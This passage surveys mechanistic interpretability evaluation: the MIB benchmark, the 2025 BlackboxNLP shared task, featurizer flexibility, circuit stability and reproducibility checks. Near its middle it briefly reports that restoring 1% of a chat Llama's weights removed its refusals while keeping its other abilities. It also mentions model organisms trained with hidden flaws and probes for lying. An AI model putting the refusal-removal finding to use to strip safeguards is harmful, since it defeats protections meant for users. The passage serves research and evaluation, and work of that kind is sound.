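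*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that a feature can contribute to the output consistently without always favouring the same words. A test for one fixed effect might miss such a feature. None of these papers repeats MIB's comparison with better SAEs, so they give reasons to use SAEs carefully but don't overturn MIB's result. That result also agrees with AxBench, where SAEs did poorly compared with simple steering methods, although the two benchmarks share authors.

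### When a featurizer can find anything

DAS and the other methods in the main comparison look for variables along straight directions in activation space, except for SAEs, whose features pass through a simple non-linear step. A more flexible featurizer might find the carry if a model stores it in a more complicated way, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this flexibility can make the test meaningless. They proved that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm and any network there is a featurizer that matches the two with perfect IIA.

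Addition roughly illustrates the argument. If every input produces a different activation vector, a complex enough featurizer can recognise the vector for 17 + 25. It can then compute the carry itself and put the result in one feature, while the other features record the rest of the input. After the researcher replaces the carry, the features describe 17 + 25 with a carry of 0. No real input produces this combination, so the inverse function can convert it into any unused activation vector, including one that makes the network output 32. The test then gives a perfect score even if the network never computed a carry, because the featurizer computed it.

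The proof needs assumptions about the inputs, the network and the algorithm.

| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | This is true of text |
| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer | It is almost certain for a transformer with random initial weights, ignoring rounding, and seems nearly true in practice |
| At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output | It can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs |
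| The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables | This is likely for a reasonable algorithm and a large network |
| The network solves the task | Researchers would rarely look for an algorithm otherwise |

The theorem proves only that such a featurizer exists, not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran training experiments that compared single neurons, linear featurizers like those in DAS, and a non-linear network designed to be invertible.

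The first task repeated an experiment from the original research on DAS. A small network receives two pairs of items and has to output true if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither, and false if they are equal in only one. With a linear featurizer, the match between the network and two of the algorithms became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores the result of each comparison. With the non-linear featurizer, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent location disappeared. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible featurizer reached an IIA above 80%.

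The second task was indirect object identification in the Pythia models, a family of language models with public versions from many stages of training. The algorithm's single variable recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Non-linear featurizers matched the algorithm to models with random weights with 100% accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after full training, but the featurizers could still match the algorithm to them, though less accurately than before training. The problem therefore also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover, since the theorem assumes that the network solves the task.

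The largest model in the experiment began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible featurizer scored nearly perfectly throughout, so its score was no evidence of what the model had learned. The linear featurizer's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this makes linear featurizers look more trustworthy, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. The linear featurizer sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

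Flexible featurizers failed on one proposed algorithm for the equality task, which starts by copying the first item. No featurizer matched it much more than 50% of the time. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear network was too small. Its failure shows that a featurizer may not find a perfect match even when one exists in theory.

### The probing problem again

This dilemma closely resembles the earlier dispute about how complex a probe should be. A featurizer, like a probe, is a trained function, and a flexible one can learn the algorithm just as a flexible probe could memorise labels. Intervening on activations was meant to avoid this weakness of probes by testing what the model uses. Tiago Pimentel, who had argued in 2020 for always choosing the best-performing probe, even if it is more complex, supervised the new research on what justifies any limit on complexity.

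The simplest remedy is to allow only linear featurizers, as DAS does. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the model stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this restriction, noting that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. The lack of examples may be partly due to the tools researchers use. The paper also describes a similar disagreement in neuroscience, where some researchers consider linear mappings between brain activity and models too permissive and others too restrictive.

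*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear featurizers can also mislead, by joining causally unrelated features to imitate a variable. In one case, the featurizer made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The intervention changed the output as predicted, but through a connection that the model does not normally use for that purpose. Featurizers that only rotate the vector failed on tasks that needed more flexibility, but adding another linear step made false connections more likely.

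Neel Nanda, Geiger, Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange had already examined a related problem and shown that replacing part of a vector can produce the expected output by activating a normally dormant pathway. Geiger and others later disputed how serious this "interpretability illusion" was. Researchers from both communities were therefore questioning the same kind of evidence.

Other remedies come from research on probes. Researchers can compare a featurizer's accuracy with its complexity, repeat the test on a network with random weights, or test the featurizer on inputs unlike its training data. On the indirect object task, Sutter and colleagues found that their non-linear featurizer worked on new sentences with names from its training data but failed on sentences with new names. An ordinary split between training and test data would not have revealed this failure.

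MIB uses separate names in the private test set for that task, which gives some protection against this. But its causal-variable results don't include a network with random weights, so they don't show how much of its score a featurizer could get from a model that had learned nothing. This omission matters more for flexible featurizers, such as a non-linear entry in the 2025 competition, than for DAS.

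## The 2025 open competition and later use of the benchmark

On 14 May 2025, a month after Mueller and colleagues released MIB, the organisers of BlackboxNLP invited other researchers to compete on it. In 2018 the workshop's founders had asked for shared tasks, and this competition was the first shared task at the workshop to rank methods. It also tested whether anyone besides MIB's makers would use the benchmark.

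BlackboxNLP gave teams 11 weeks to produce results and another week to write a report of up to four pages. Teams uploaded their circuits or featurizers in the formats MIB's leaderboards already used, and the organisers scored them on the private test set.

Teams could skip most of the benchmark. One team lists only three combinations of task and model as mandatory in the circuit track: the indirect-object task with GPT-2 Small and with Qwen-2.5, and the colour questions with Qwen-2.5. GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 are MIB's two smallest language models, so a team could enter without much computing power.

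### Who entered

Few teams entered the competition. Arad and colleagues received eight methods for circuits from three teams and two methods for causal variables from a fourth. According to the preface to the BlackboxNLP 2025 proceedings, the whole workshop received 99 submissions but accepted only three papers from competitors, all about circuits.

Those three papers share the main title *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, so they are easier to tell apart by author. One is by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues at LMU Munich, another is by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues at the Technion, and the third is by Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues.

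The four teams came from only three research groups. Lea Hirlimann led the team that entered the causal variable track, and eight of its nine members were also on Mondorf's team. Yaniv Nikankin, Dana Arad, Anja Reusch and Yonatan Belinkov, four of the seven members of the Technion team, had helped to build MIB. Arad and Belinkov were also among the eight organisers who wrote the official report on the competition. The Technion team chose its settings using the public validation sets, but outsiders can't check any team's final scores because the test data are private.

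That leaves two groups with no part in making MIB, one of which entered both tracks. No AI company's interpretability team took part.

### How the circuit methods worked

Most methods for finding circuits first score every connection and then choose which ones to keep. Mondorf's team tried to improve the scores by averaging the results of the three versions of attribution patching that come with MIB, each of which gives a somewhat different estimate of how much a connection matters. A connection with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, for example, gets 0.4. The average worked better than taking the highest score, which would keep connections with a high score from any one version, or the lowest, which would keep only those with high scores from all three.

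The same team also trained a mask to identify which connections the model can do without, starting from the scores from integrated gradients. A mask value lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't show whether a connection helps or hinders the model, so the team had to restore the sign afterwards. Their final entry, the hybrid, averages the mask with the three attribution scores.

They searched for the training settings that gave the lowest CMD minus CPR on the validation data. The rules allowed this, but it means they tuned the method to the benchmark's own scores.

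The Technion team kept the scores from integrated gradients and worked on how to choose connections. They had noticed that some scores change sign depending on the examples used. On the indirect object task, 9.1% of the connections in GPT-2 appeared helpful in some of ten random resamples of the training data and harmful in others. The figure was 6.5% for Qwen on the colour questions.

They therefore calculated an interval around each connection's average score:

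average ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √10

Suppose a connection's ten scores average 0.2 and the cut-off is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.32, and the team keeps the connection. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, and the team drops the connection. The test is more lenient than it looks because it divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of resamples, so extra resamples narrow the interval without adding any data.

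The team made a second change to improve CMD, the distance between circuit and model. MIB ignores the sign of the scores when it builds circuits for CMD, so connections that hinder the task can take up too many places in the circuit. The team reserved a fixed share of places, such as 60%, for the connections with the highest positive scores.

They also replaced the usual greedy search with integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination under a set of rules. Here the program looks for the set with the highest total score:

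maximise Σ *a*(*e*) *x*(*e*), subject to Σ *x*(*e*) ≤ *k*

The score of connection *e* is *a*(*e*), and *x*(*e*) is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 if not. The limit on circuit size is *k*, and further rules prevent dead ends in the circuit. A greedy search may take two connections that score 0.3 each and miss one that scores 0.9 because it can be reached only through one that scores 0.1. Integer programming would find the connections that score 0.1 and 0.9, which total 1.0 instead of 0.6.

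The program found sets of connections with much higher total scores, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that attribution scores don't match the true importance of the connections. Adding up scores also assumes that each connection has the same effect whatever else is in the circuit, which is false when a model has backup components.

Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output. In the Mary-and-John task, one path might lead from the second "John" to a head that detects the repeated name, and then to the head that copies "Mary". A single connection can belong to many paths, so patching it disturbs all of them. Their method changes only the part of each message that travelled along the chosen path, either removing it or replacing it with what the counterfactual sentence would have produced. On GPT-2, the method recovered the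 circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand.

### The circuit scores

The table covers the three mandatory combinations. Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. CPR also rewards circuits that outperform the full model.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2, indirect objects | CPR, Qwen, indirect objects | CPR, Qwen, colours | CMD, GPT-2, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen, colours |
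|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on inputs, public test set | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs, private test set | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Munich, averaged attribution scores | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Munich, mask | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Munich, hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
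| Technion, better selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Brunello's team, whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The organisers' report prints the last figure under arithmetic, but Brunello's team didn't test arithmetic, so it almost certainly belongs to the colour questions.

On GPT-2 the hybrid reached a CPR of 2.43. The organisers compare this with 1.85 for integrated gradients, the best attribution baseline, and 2.30 for exact activation patching. They label all three as private test scores. But according to Mondorf and colleagues, 1.85 is the figure MIB's makers published for the public set, and the same baseline scores 1.89 on the private set. The hybrid still clearly beats that baseline. Its lead over exact patching is doubtful, because the 2.30 also seems to come from the public set, where the hybrid scored only 2.23.

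For CMD, the conclusion depends on which baseline score is used. On the colour questions, the hybrid's error of 0.04 is 0.01 below the baseline's private score of 0.05, but half the baseline's other score of 0.08. Averaged over the three combinations, the hybrid and the baseline both score 0.03. The Technion entry, which the organisers single out for its strong CMD scores, equals the private baseline on two of these combinations and does worse on the third.

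Two teams got baseline scores that differed from the published ones. Mondorf's team could not reproduce them exactly on the public set. On GPT-2, the Technion team measured a CPR of 2.49 for its own baseline, which uses integrated gradients and greedy selection, and 2.51 for its improved method. Both are far above the published baseline's 1.85, perhaps because the groups turned the same kind of scores into circuits in different ways. The improved method's gain of 0.02 means little because it is much smaller than the 0.64 difference between the two versions of the baseline.

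The Technion team's tests also show that a technique's results can depend heavily on the model. Dropping unstable connections lowered the CMD for indirect objects from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma, but raised it from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen. In the competition, the team's entry had a CMD of 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama-3.1, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients and 0.74 for random circuits. The whole-path method did well on GPT-2, but its CPR for indirect objects with Qwen was 0.35, not far above a random ranking.

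Most of the results table is empty. Of the 11 combinations of model and task, the Technion team covered nine, and each of the others covered three. Nobody submitted circuits for the challenging science questions or for the small transformer whose true circuit is known. Without entries for that transformer, the results can't show whether methods with higher scores find circuits closer to the true one.

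Arad and colleagues note that they did not compare running times, and that some gaps may exist only because a team ran out of memory or couldn't get enough processors before the deadline. Computing requirements matter for judging the hybrid, which needs three attribution methods and 1,000 training steps, while the baseline is just one of those methods. Integer programming also becomes very slow as the number of connections grows, and Nikankin and colleagues considered its gains modest.

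### Non-linear layers for distributed alignment search

Hirlimann's team tried to improve distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns straight directions in activation space and had ranked first in MIB's original comparison. The team added a small non-linear network to the stage that mixes features:

*x̂* = tanh(*W*₂ GELU(*W*₁*x*))

The matrix *W*₁ expands the vector *x*, and *W*₂ shrinks it again. GELU and tanh are nonlinear, so the result can depend on combinations of features in ways that a linear direction can't capture. In the simpler orthogonal variant, the features pass only through tanh.

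The table gives the percentage of interventions that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers, with the figure for the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal variant | Full non-linear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry in addition, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
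| Position of the answer, Llama | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Position of the answer, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Letter of the answer, Qwen | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

The gains on facts about cities are large. For the country, the score rises from 58% to 70%, which more than doubles the lead over the roughly 50% that doing nothing would score. The simpler version does almost as well as the full one, so the extra network adds little. The orthogonal variant did not help with the carry, which fits the suspicion that the models don't have a carry variable. The full version has no score for the carry. The team submitted nothing for Gemma.

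The organisers warn that a flexible featurizer can learn a variable that the model doesn't have, as Sutter and colleagues proved, and they ask for more controls before anyone trusts these gains. They report that the team used the extra network only during training. If the submitted featurizer contains only linear directions, the warning applies less strongly, because it is much less able than the featurizers in Sutter's proof to learn a variable the model lacks.

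But replacing a straight direction can also exaggerate its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied cases where replacing one learned direction changes a model's output more than replacing the whole vector. In one example, Qwen must continue a film review with "great" or "terrible". Replacing a single DAS direction just before the output moved the model's preference three times as far as replacing the whole vector there. The effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so if one part contributes 3 and the total is 1, the rest must contribute about −2.

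Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of this excess to DAS training, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole vector instead, most of the excess disappeared. They cite the competition's featurizers as an example where a higher score may reflect either better localisation or just a larger excess. They propose comparing every learned effect with the effect of replacing the whole vector at the same place. This comparison is difficult for facts about cities, because replacing the whole vector also changes the facts that should stay the same.

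### A new leader and a dispute over the score

The leaderboards stayed open after the workshop. A listing of the site's code on Hugging Face from August 2025 shows 108 changes by five people, including recent fixes to how it handled the science questions. The site was still ranking new methods in September 2026, when Arora and colleagues, at Stanford, were first for circuits with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. They led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

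Their method, Matryoshka attribution, gives every component or connection an adjustable score. Each training step draws a random budget, such as 50 connections or 5,000. It keeps that many of the highest-scoring connections, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores so that the model still favors the right answer. A single training run therefore produces a ranking that works for circuits of all sizes, whereas earlier masks needed a new run for each size. Training also closely imitates how MIB scores circuits, which helps explain the size of the lead.

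Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their circuits with those released by Arora's team at Stanford, using the public test set and circuits made of whole components. They found that most of the Stanford lead in CPR came from circuits that preferred the right answer more strongly than the full model does. By their figures, the Stanford circuits have an average CMD of about 0.92 over 12 combinations, compared with 0.24 for their own. Random circuits usually score around 0.7, so the method that ranks first on performance can be worse than random circuits at imitating the model. Arora's team had not designed its circuits to imitate the model, and those circuits did recover the model's behaviour at smaller sizes than Vaidyanathan's.

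Both groups proposed new scores in response. Arora and colleagues use "compactness", which counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap faithfulness at 1, so exceeding the model's performance doesn't raise a circuit's score. Both groups average their scores over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight. The groups agree on what is wrong with CPR but have not settled on a replacement, and future papers may report any of the three scores.

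Arora's team also extended the benchmark into MIB+, adding eight grammar and arithmetic tasks and finer parts such as single neurons and sparse autoencoder features. Outside the benchmark, they used their method to find which changes during training had taught a chat version of Llama to refuse requests. Restoring 1% of the model's weights to their earlier values removed the refusals and kept its other abilities. This is some evidence that a method that does well on MIB can also answer a practical question.

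### Other papers that used MIB

Several papers have used MIB to support their own claims. On the five Llama tasks, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that relevance patching had the best CMD on three and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses MIB's prompts and both of its circuit scores to test whether the vectors for possible answers already reveal which parts of a model lead to them. Its results were comparable to those of attribution patching, which was enough because the paper didn't aim to beat other methods.

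*From Directions to Regions* (2026) tests a featurizer called MFA, which divides activation space into regions and describes each with its own directions. As with sparse autoencoders, MFA learns its features without labels, and a mask then selects among them. MFA beat DAS on the continent variable and came within two points of DAS on the others with Llama. This suggests that the weak results of sparse autoencoders on MIB don't extend to all methods that learn without labels. However, the scores come from the validation data, so they are not official results.

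*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) is the most careful reuse of MIB. It runs a fixed version of MIB's own evaluation code, so the new scores and the published baselines come from the same program. This avoids the problem Mondorf's team had reproducing baselines. The paper needed 1,188 training runs to cover every layer and position. On the multiple-choice tasks, the best place to intervene moved from the answer's letter in early layers to the last word in late ones, a shift that MIB's two summary figures don't show. On facts about cities, the method did no better than a random set of directions.

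Other papers adopted MIB's terms or objected to its design. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a later estimate. It distinguishes methods that score nodes from those that score edges, as MIB does, and states which output it measures. Anchoring is not one of MIB's tasks, so the overlap is a small sign of a common vocabulary.

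*PLOT* (2026) criticises MIB for mixing pairs of inputs where the causal variable changes with pairs where it stays the same. If nine out of ten pairs require no change, a featurizer that has found nothing scores 90%. The paper reports accuracy on the two kinds separately, which any user of MIB could do without new data. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB tests whether a method finds the right parts but not whether anyone can explain what they do. It introduces a separate benchmark for explanations, using the small transformers with known circuits that had also inspired part of MIB. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) credits MIB with standardising evaluation, but shows that a circuit score can rank the worse of two circuits of the same size higher.

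*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites both the Munich and the Technion competition entries, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) cites the Munich one. These citations show that other researchers know about the entries, but they are weaker evidence of the benchmark's use than papers that run it.

Some of the most active users have ties to MIB's makers. Christopher Potts, of the Stanford team, had given them early feedback. Vaidyanathan wrote another 2026 paper on activation patching with Aaron Mueller. Tanyel and Ayvaz, who work at a centre for industrial software in Denmark, are less closely connected to MIB's makers, but they mainly re-examined results from an older benchmark.

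It is harder to tell whether the AI companies use MIB, since their interpretability teams could run it internally without publishing the results. They may have little reason to use it, because its simple tasks and small models are far from the safety-related work that teams such as Neel Nanda's at Google DeepMind now prefer.

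## Checks on whether interpretability results hold up

In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP asked researchers to compete on a common test, and in 2026 to repeat published experiments and find out how far the results hold. Such checks matter for MIB too, because a ranking of methods is more useful if the methods would give similar answers with other examples or settings.

### The Reproducibility Challenge of 2026

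The organisers wrote in their call for papers that work of this kind is "typically challenging to publish". They created a track for it, with anonymous review and a six-page limit, and modelled the challenge on a similar one in machine learning.

Participants chose a published paper and could test it under four themes. Under baselines, they could tune the methods used for comparison in the paper, or add simple and random ones. Under ablation, they could remove parts of the paper's method to see which ones produced its gains. Under generalisability, they could try the method on other models, tasks or software. Under evaluation, they could score it with different measures and ask people whether it was useful.

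BlackboxNLP (2026) welcomed negative results under every theme, as evidence of where a claim stops being true. The organisers said they wanted to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity. As a hopeful example, they cited a paper on choosing sparse autoencoder features for steering by Arad, Aaron Mueller and Belinkov, who were all workshop organisers.

The challenge's reading list has five academic papers and two posts from LessWrong, the forum where much of the mechanistic community used to publish. Neel Nanda co-wrote the post on the difficulty of using activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The list also includes Nanda's BlackboxNLP paper on the Othello network.

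### A test of rhyme planning

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), written for a reproducibility track with the same four themes, tested a well-known result from Anthropic. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. They concluded that the model had planned its rhyme.

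Outsiders can't repeat this on Anthropic's private model, so Jacopin used four small open models in seven combinations of model, feature set and rhyme. In each combination, the intervention worked at only one position, which was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the model had to produce the rhyme. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The effect was large enough to change what the model wrote in only two of the seven combinations.

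Jacopin then let the models write a whole line and intervened at the line break before it. In one Gemma combination, the added word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the line's ending did not change to rhyme with it. When the intervention added "around" and the poem called for a rhyme with "out", a typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out". Finally, Jacopin replaced Gemma's entire vector at the line break, in every layer, with the vector from a poem that called for another rhyme. The rhyme changed to match in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced, a difference that could be due to chance.

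Jacopin calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation. The open models are perhaps 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and other researchers have reported that planning gets stronger as models grow. Jacopin also had to find features by a different method, which is more likely to find features involved in writing a word than features involved in planning one. The last test, however, did not use features.

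In the controls, randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, so the position of an effect is weak evidence of planning. In one combination, swapping the added feature for a similar one raised the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, but the target word's probability was still only 0.9% because the baseline was so small. A paper that reported only the ratio for one hand-picked feature could therefore make the effect look negligible or enormous, depending on the feature chosen.

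### Findings that depend on the text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), an older paper on the challenge's reading list, shows why researchers should try more than one dataset. It examines which sentences most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were all about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

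Two people looked for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 20 of 25 sets of the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron, but also in 27 of 33 sets of the sentences furthest along a random direction in activation space. When the sentences were drawn at random, both found a pattern in only 4 of 29 sets. The patterns are therefore real features of the sentences, but they don't show that a neuron stands for one concept. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another.

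Text can mislead probes in another way. The reading list includes a 2025 paper by Gerard Boxo and colleagues on linear probes that rely on textual evidence. If a researcher trains a probe to detect lying using prompts that tell the model to lie, the probe may respond to the text of the instruction and fail on a model that lies without being told to.

### How much circuits change

Circuits also depend on the examples used to find them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (ICML 2026), Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard of the Université Grenoble Alpes measured this dependence. They applied attribution patching and its variants, the family that includes MIB's best baselines, to GPT-2 Small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must name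 a year later than the one in the prompt.

Their main tool was the bootstrap. A researcher draws examples at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Some examples appear several times and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times, found a circuit each time, and compared the circuits in pairs with the Jaccard index:

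J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Two circuits of six connections each that share five connections have a Jaccard index of 5/7, or 0.71. The team also tried new examples from the same generator and reworded prompts. Circuit error is the share of examples on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the data | Overlap, all combinations | Overlap, five shared combinations | Circuit error, five shared combinations |
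|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New examples | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The study did not reword the subject-verb prompts, so the averages for the three tests are directly comparable only over the five model-task combinations they share.

The bootstrap result is very low. It is also odd, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data, but actual new data changed the circuits much less. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. It could also mean that their bootstrap overstates how much two research groups with separate datasets would disagree.

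The instability comes partly from the model and partly from the method. When the team measured each connection's effect exactly, one input at a time, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the average. Changing the examples can therefore easily move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

The researcher's settings matter at least as much. On the greater-than task, one setting produced a circuit of 10 connections for the chat version of Llama, and another produced a circuit of 28. The two shared only three connections, an overlap index of 0.086, although each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of examples. On the indirect-object task, the circuits for the same model had between 3 and 12 connections, and their outputs differed from the model's on at least 69% of examples.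 These circuits reproduce the model poorly, and they are so small that swapping a single connection changes the overlap a lot.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who publish a circuit also report its average overlap and the variation in its error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They suggest an overlap of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight bootstrap averages reaches 0.8, the one for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, where every sample gave the same circuit. They also want researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes with the counterfactual.

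The circuits found for greater-than do all fall within the same small part of the model, even if they differ in exactly which connections they include. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 possible connections, and only 464 of them appeared in any of 330 circuits found with many different settings. The Jaccard index could also miss a stable core because it gives vital and marginal connections equal weight, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

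### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Using the standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested each of the thousands of spots in the scan separately. With a 5% risk of a false alarm per test, 1,000 tests produce about 50 false alarms. Correcting for the number of tests removes most of them, and the salmon study became a well-known argument for doing so.

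*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by the Grenoble researchers and a fourth colleague, applies the lesson to neural networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that finds a convincing explanation in it has failed in much the same way. The paper collects examples for nearly every popular method. Saliency maps can still look plausible after a model's weights have been randomised, and sparse autoencoders find features that people consider interpretable even in untrained transformers. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks have found many incompatible circuits, even in random networks. The proof by Sutter and colleagues about flexible featurizers is another example.

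The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

If 2 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 3/101, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below it if none of them matches the trained one.

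Three experiments with probes show how much a comparison with random networks can change a conclusion. Probes for whether a film review is positive did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. Random weights still preserve the identity of the words, as Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman had argued in 2018. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In Pythia, probes could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the word vectors alone, before the model had processed them. But by the last layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on models with random layers.

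Failing this test means that the trained layers haven't been shown to add to what was in the input, though the information may still be present. To test other things, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise only one block of the network, or use a half-trained version. Some of these controls require no more than a single run of the model.

No control of this kind can settle a question when the data are consistent with more than one answer, as a small example in the paper shows. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If a researcher sets either part to 0, the other still gives the right output. Circuits with only A, only B or both therefore all score perfectly, and choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. The researcher can rule out the circuit with only B by setting A to 1 when the input is 0, because the network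 then outputs 1, which that circuit can't explain. The same test on B rules out the circuit with only A.

If a model has two circuits, A and B, that can each produce a behaviour, a method may return A on one sample and B on the next and have found a working circuit both times. Unstable results therefore don't necessarily mean that the method is unreliable. Either circuit may be enough for someone who only wants a part of the model that is sufficient for the behaviour, but removing only that circuit would not disable the behaviour, because the other would still work.

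### Which parts of a ranking are safe

MIB ranks methods by how their circuits behave, not by which connections the circuits contain, so the ranking can be stable even when the circuits are not. In the Grenoble bootstrap, Llama's circuits for the greater-than task had an average overlap of only 0.42, but their error stayed near 0.21, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

MIB also includes a random baseline. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, the best edge methods beat both this baseline and the node methods by far more than sampling noise in 1,000 test examples could plausibly explain. Chance is also unlikely to explain the poor results of sparse autoencoders, whose mean score was never higher than that of single dimensions. These comparisons share models and data, so they are not independent tests, but noise would rarely favour one side so consistently.

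Without error bars, nobody can tell whether the small gaps at the top would appear in another sample. These include the gap between integrated gradients and plain attribution on CMD, and those between several competition entries and the baseline. The uncertainty is greatest for the colour questions, because the private set has so few of them. If a method gets 77% of 50 independent questions right, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either way, compared with less than 3 points for 1,000 questions. All methods are scored on the same questions, so the gap between two of them may be more certain than either score, and resampling the questions would show by how much. To include the noise from training, the organisers would also have to find the circuits or featurizers again on resampled training data.

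Detecting whether a method fits its own explanation to the model requires running the method on an untrained network, and MIB's causal variable results don't include that test. Error bars would not reveal the problem. The random baseline for circuits doesn't provide the test either, because it uses random scores on a trained model. An untrained network is harder to use for circuits because it gives "Mary" and "John" almost equal probabilities, so the faithfulness ratio would divide by a number close to zero.

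### The same worries in both communities

Researchers on both sides have raised these concerns, sometimes about their own tools. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which Nanda supervised, describes how patching part of a vector can give misleading results. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the earlier paper's definition of an illusion can include explanations people would want to keep. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the researchers had trained and tested their method, but said the criticism had moved the field forward.

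A team at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme in London, studied "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that others can try to detect it. The interpretability of these models "strongly depends on training methodology", according to the full title of the team's paper, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). The team released its models and code so that others could check the experiments. An NLP laboratory in Darmstadt built software for repeating mechanistic studies, and *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the software by reproducing two of them.

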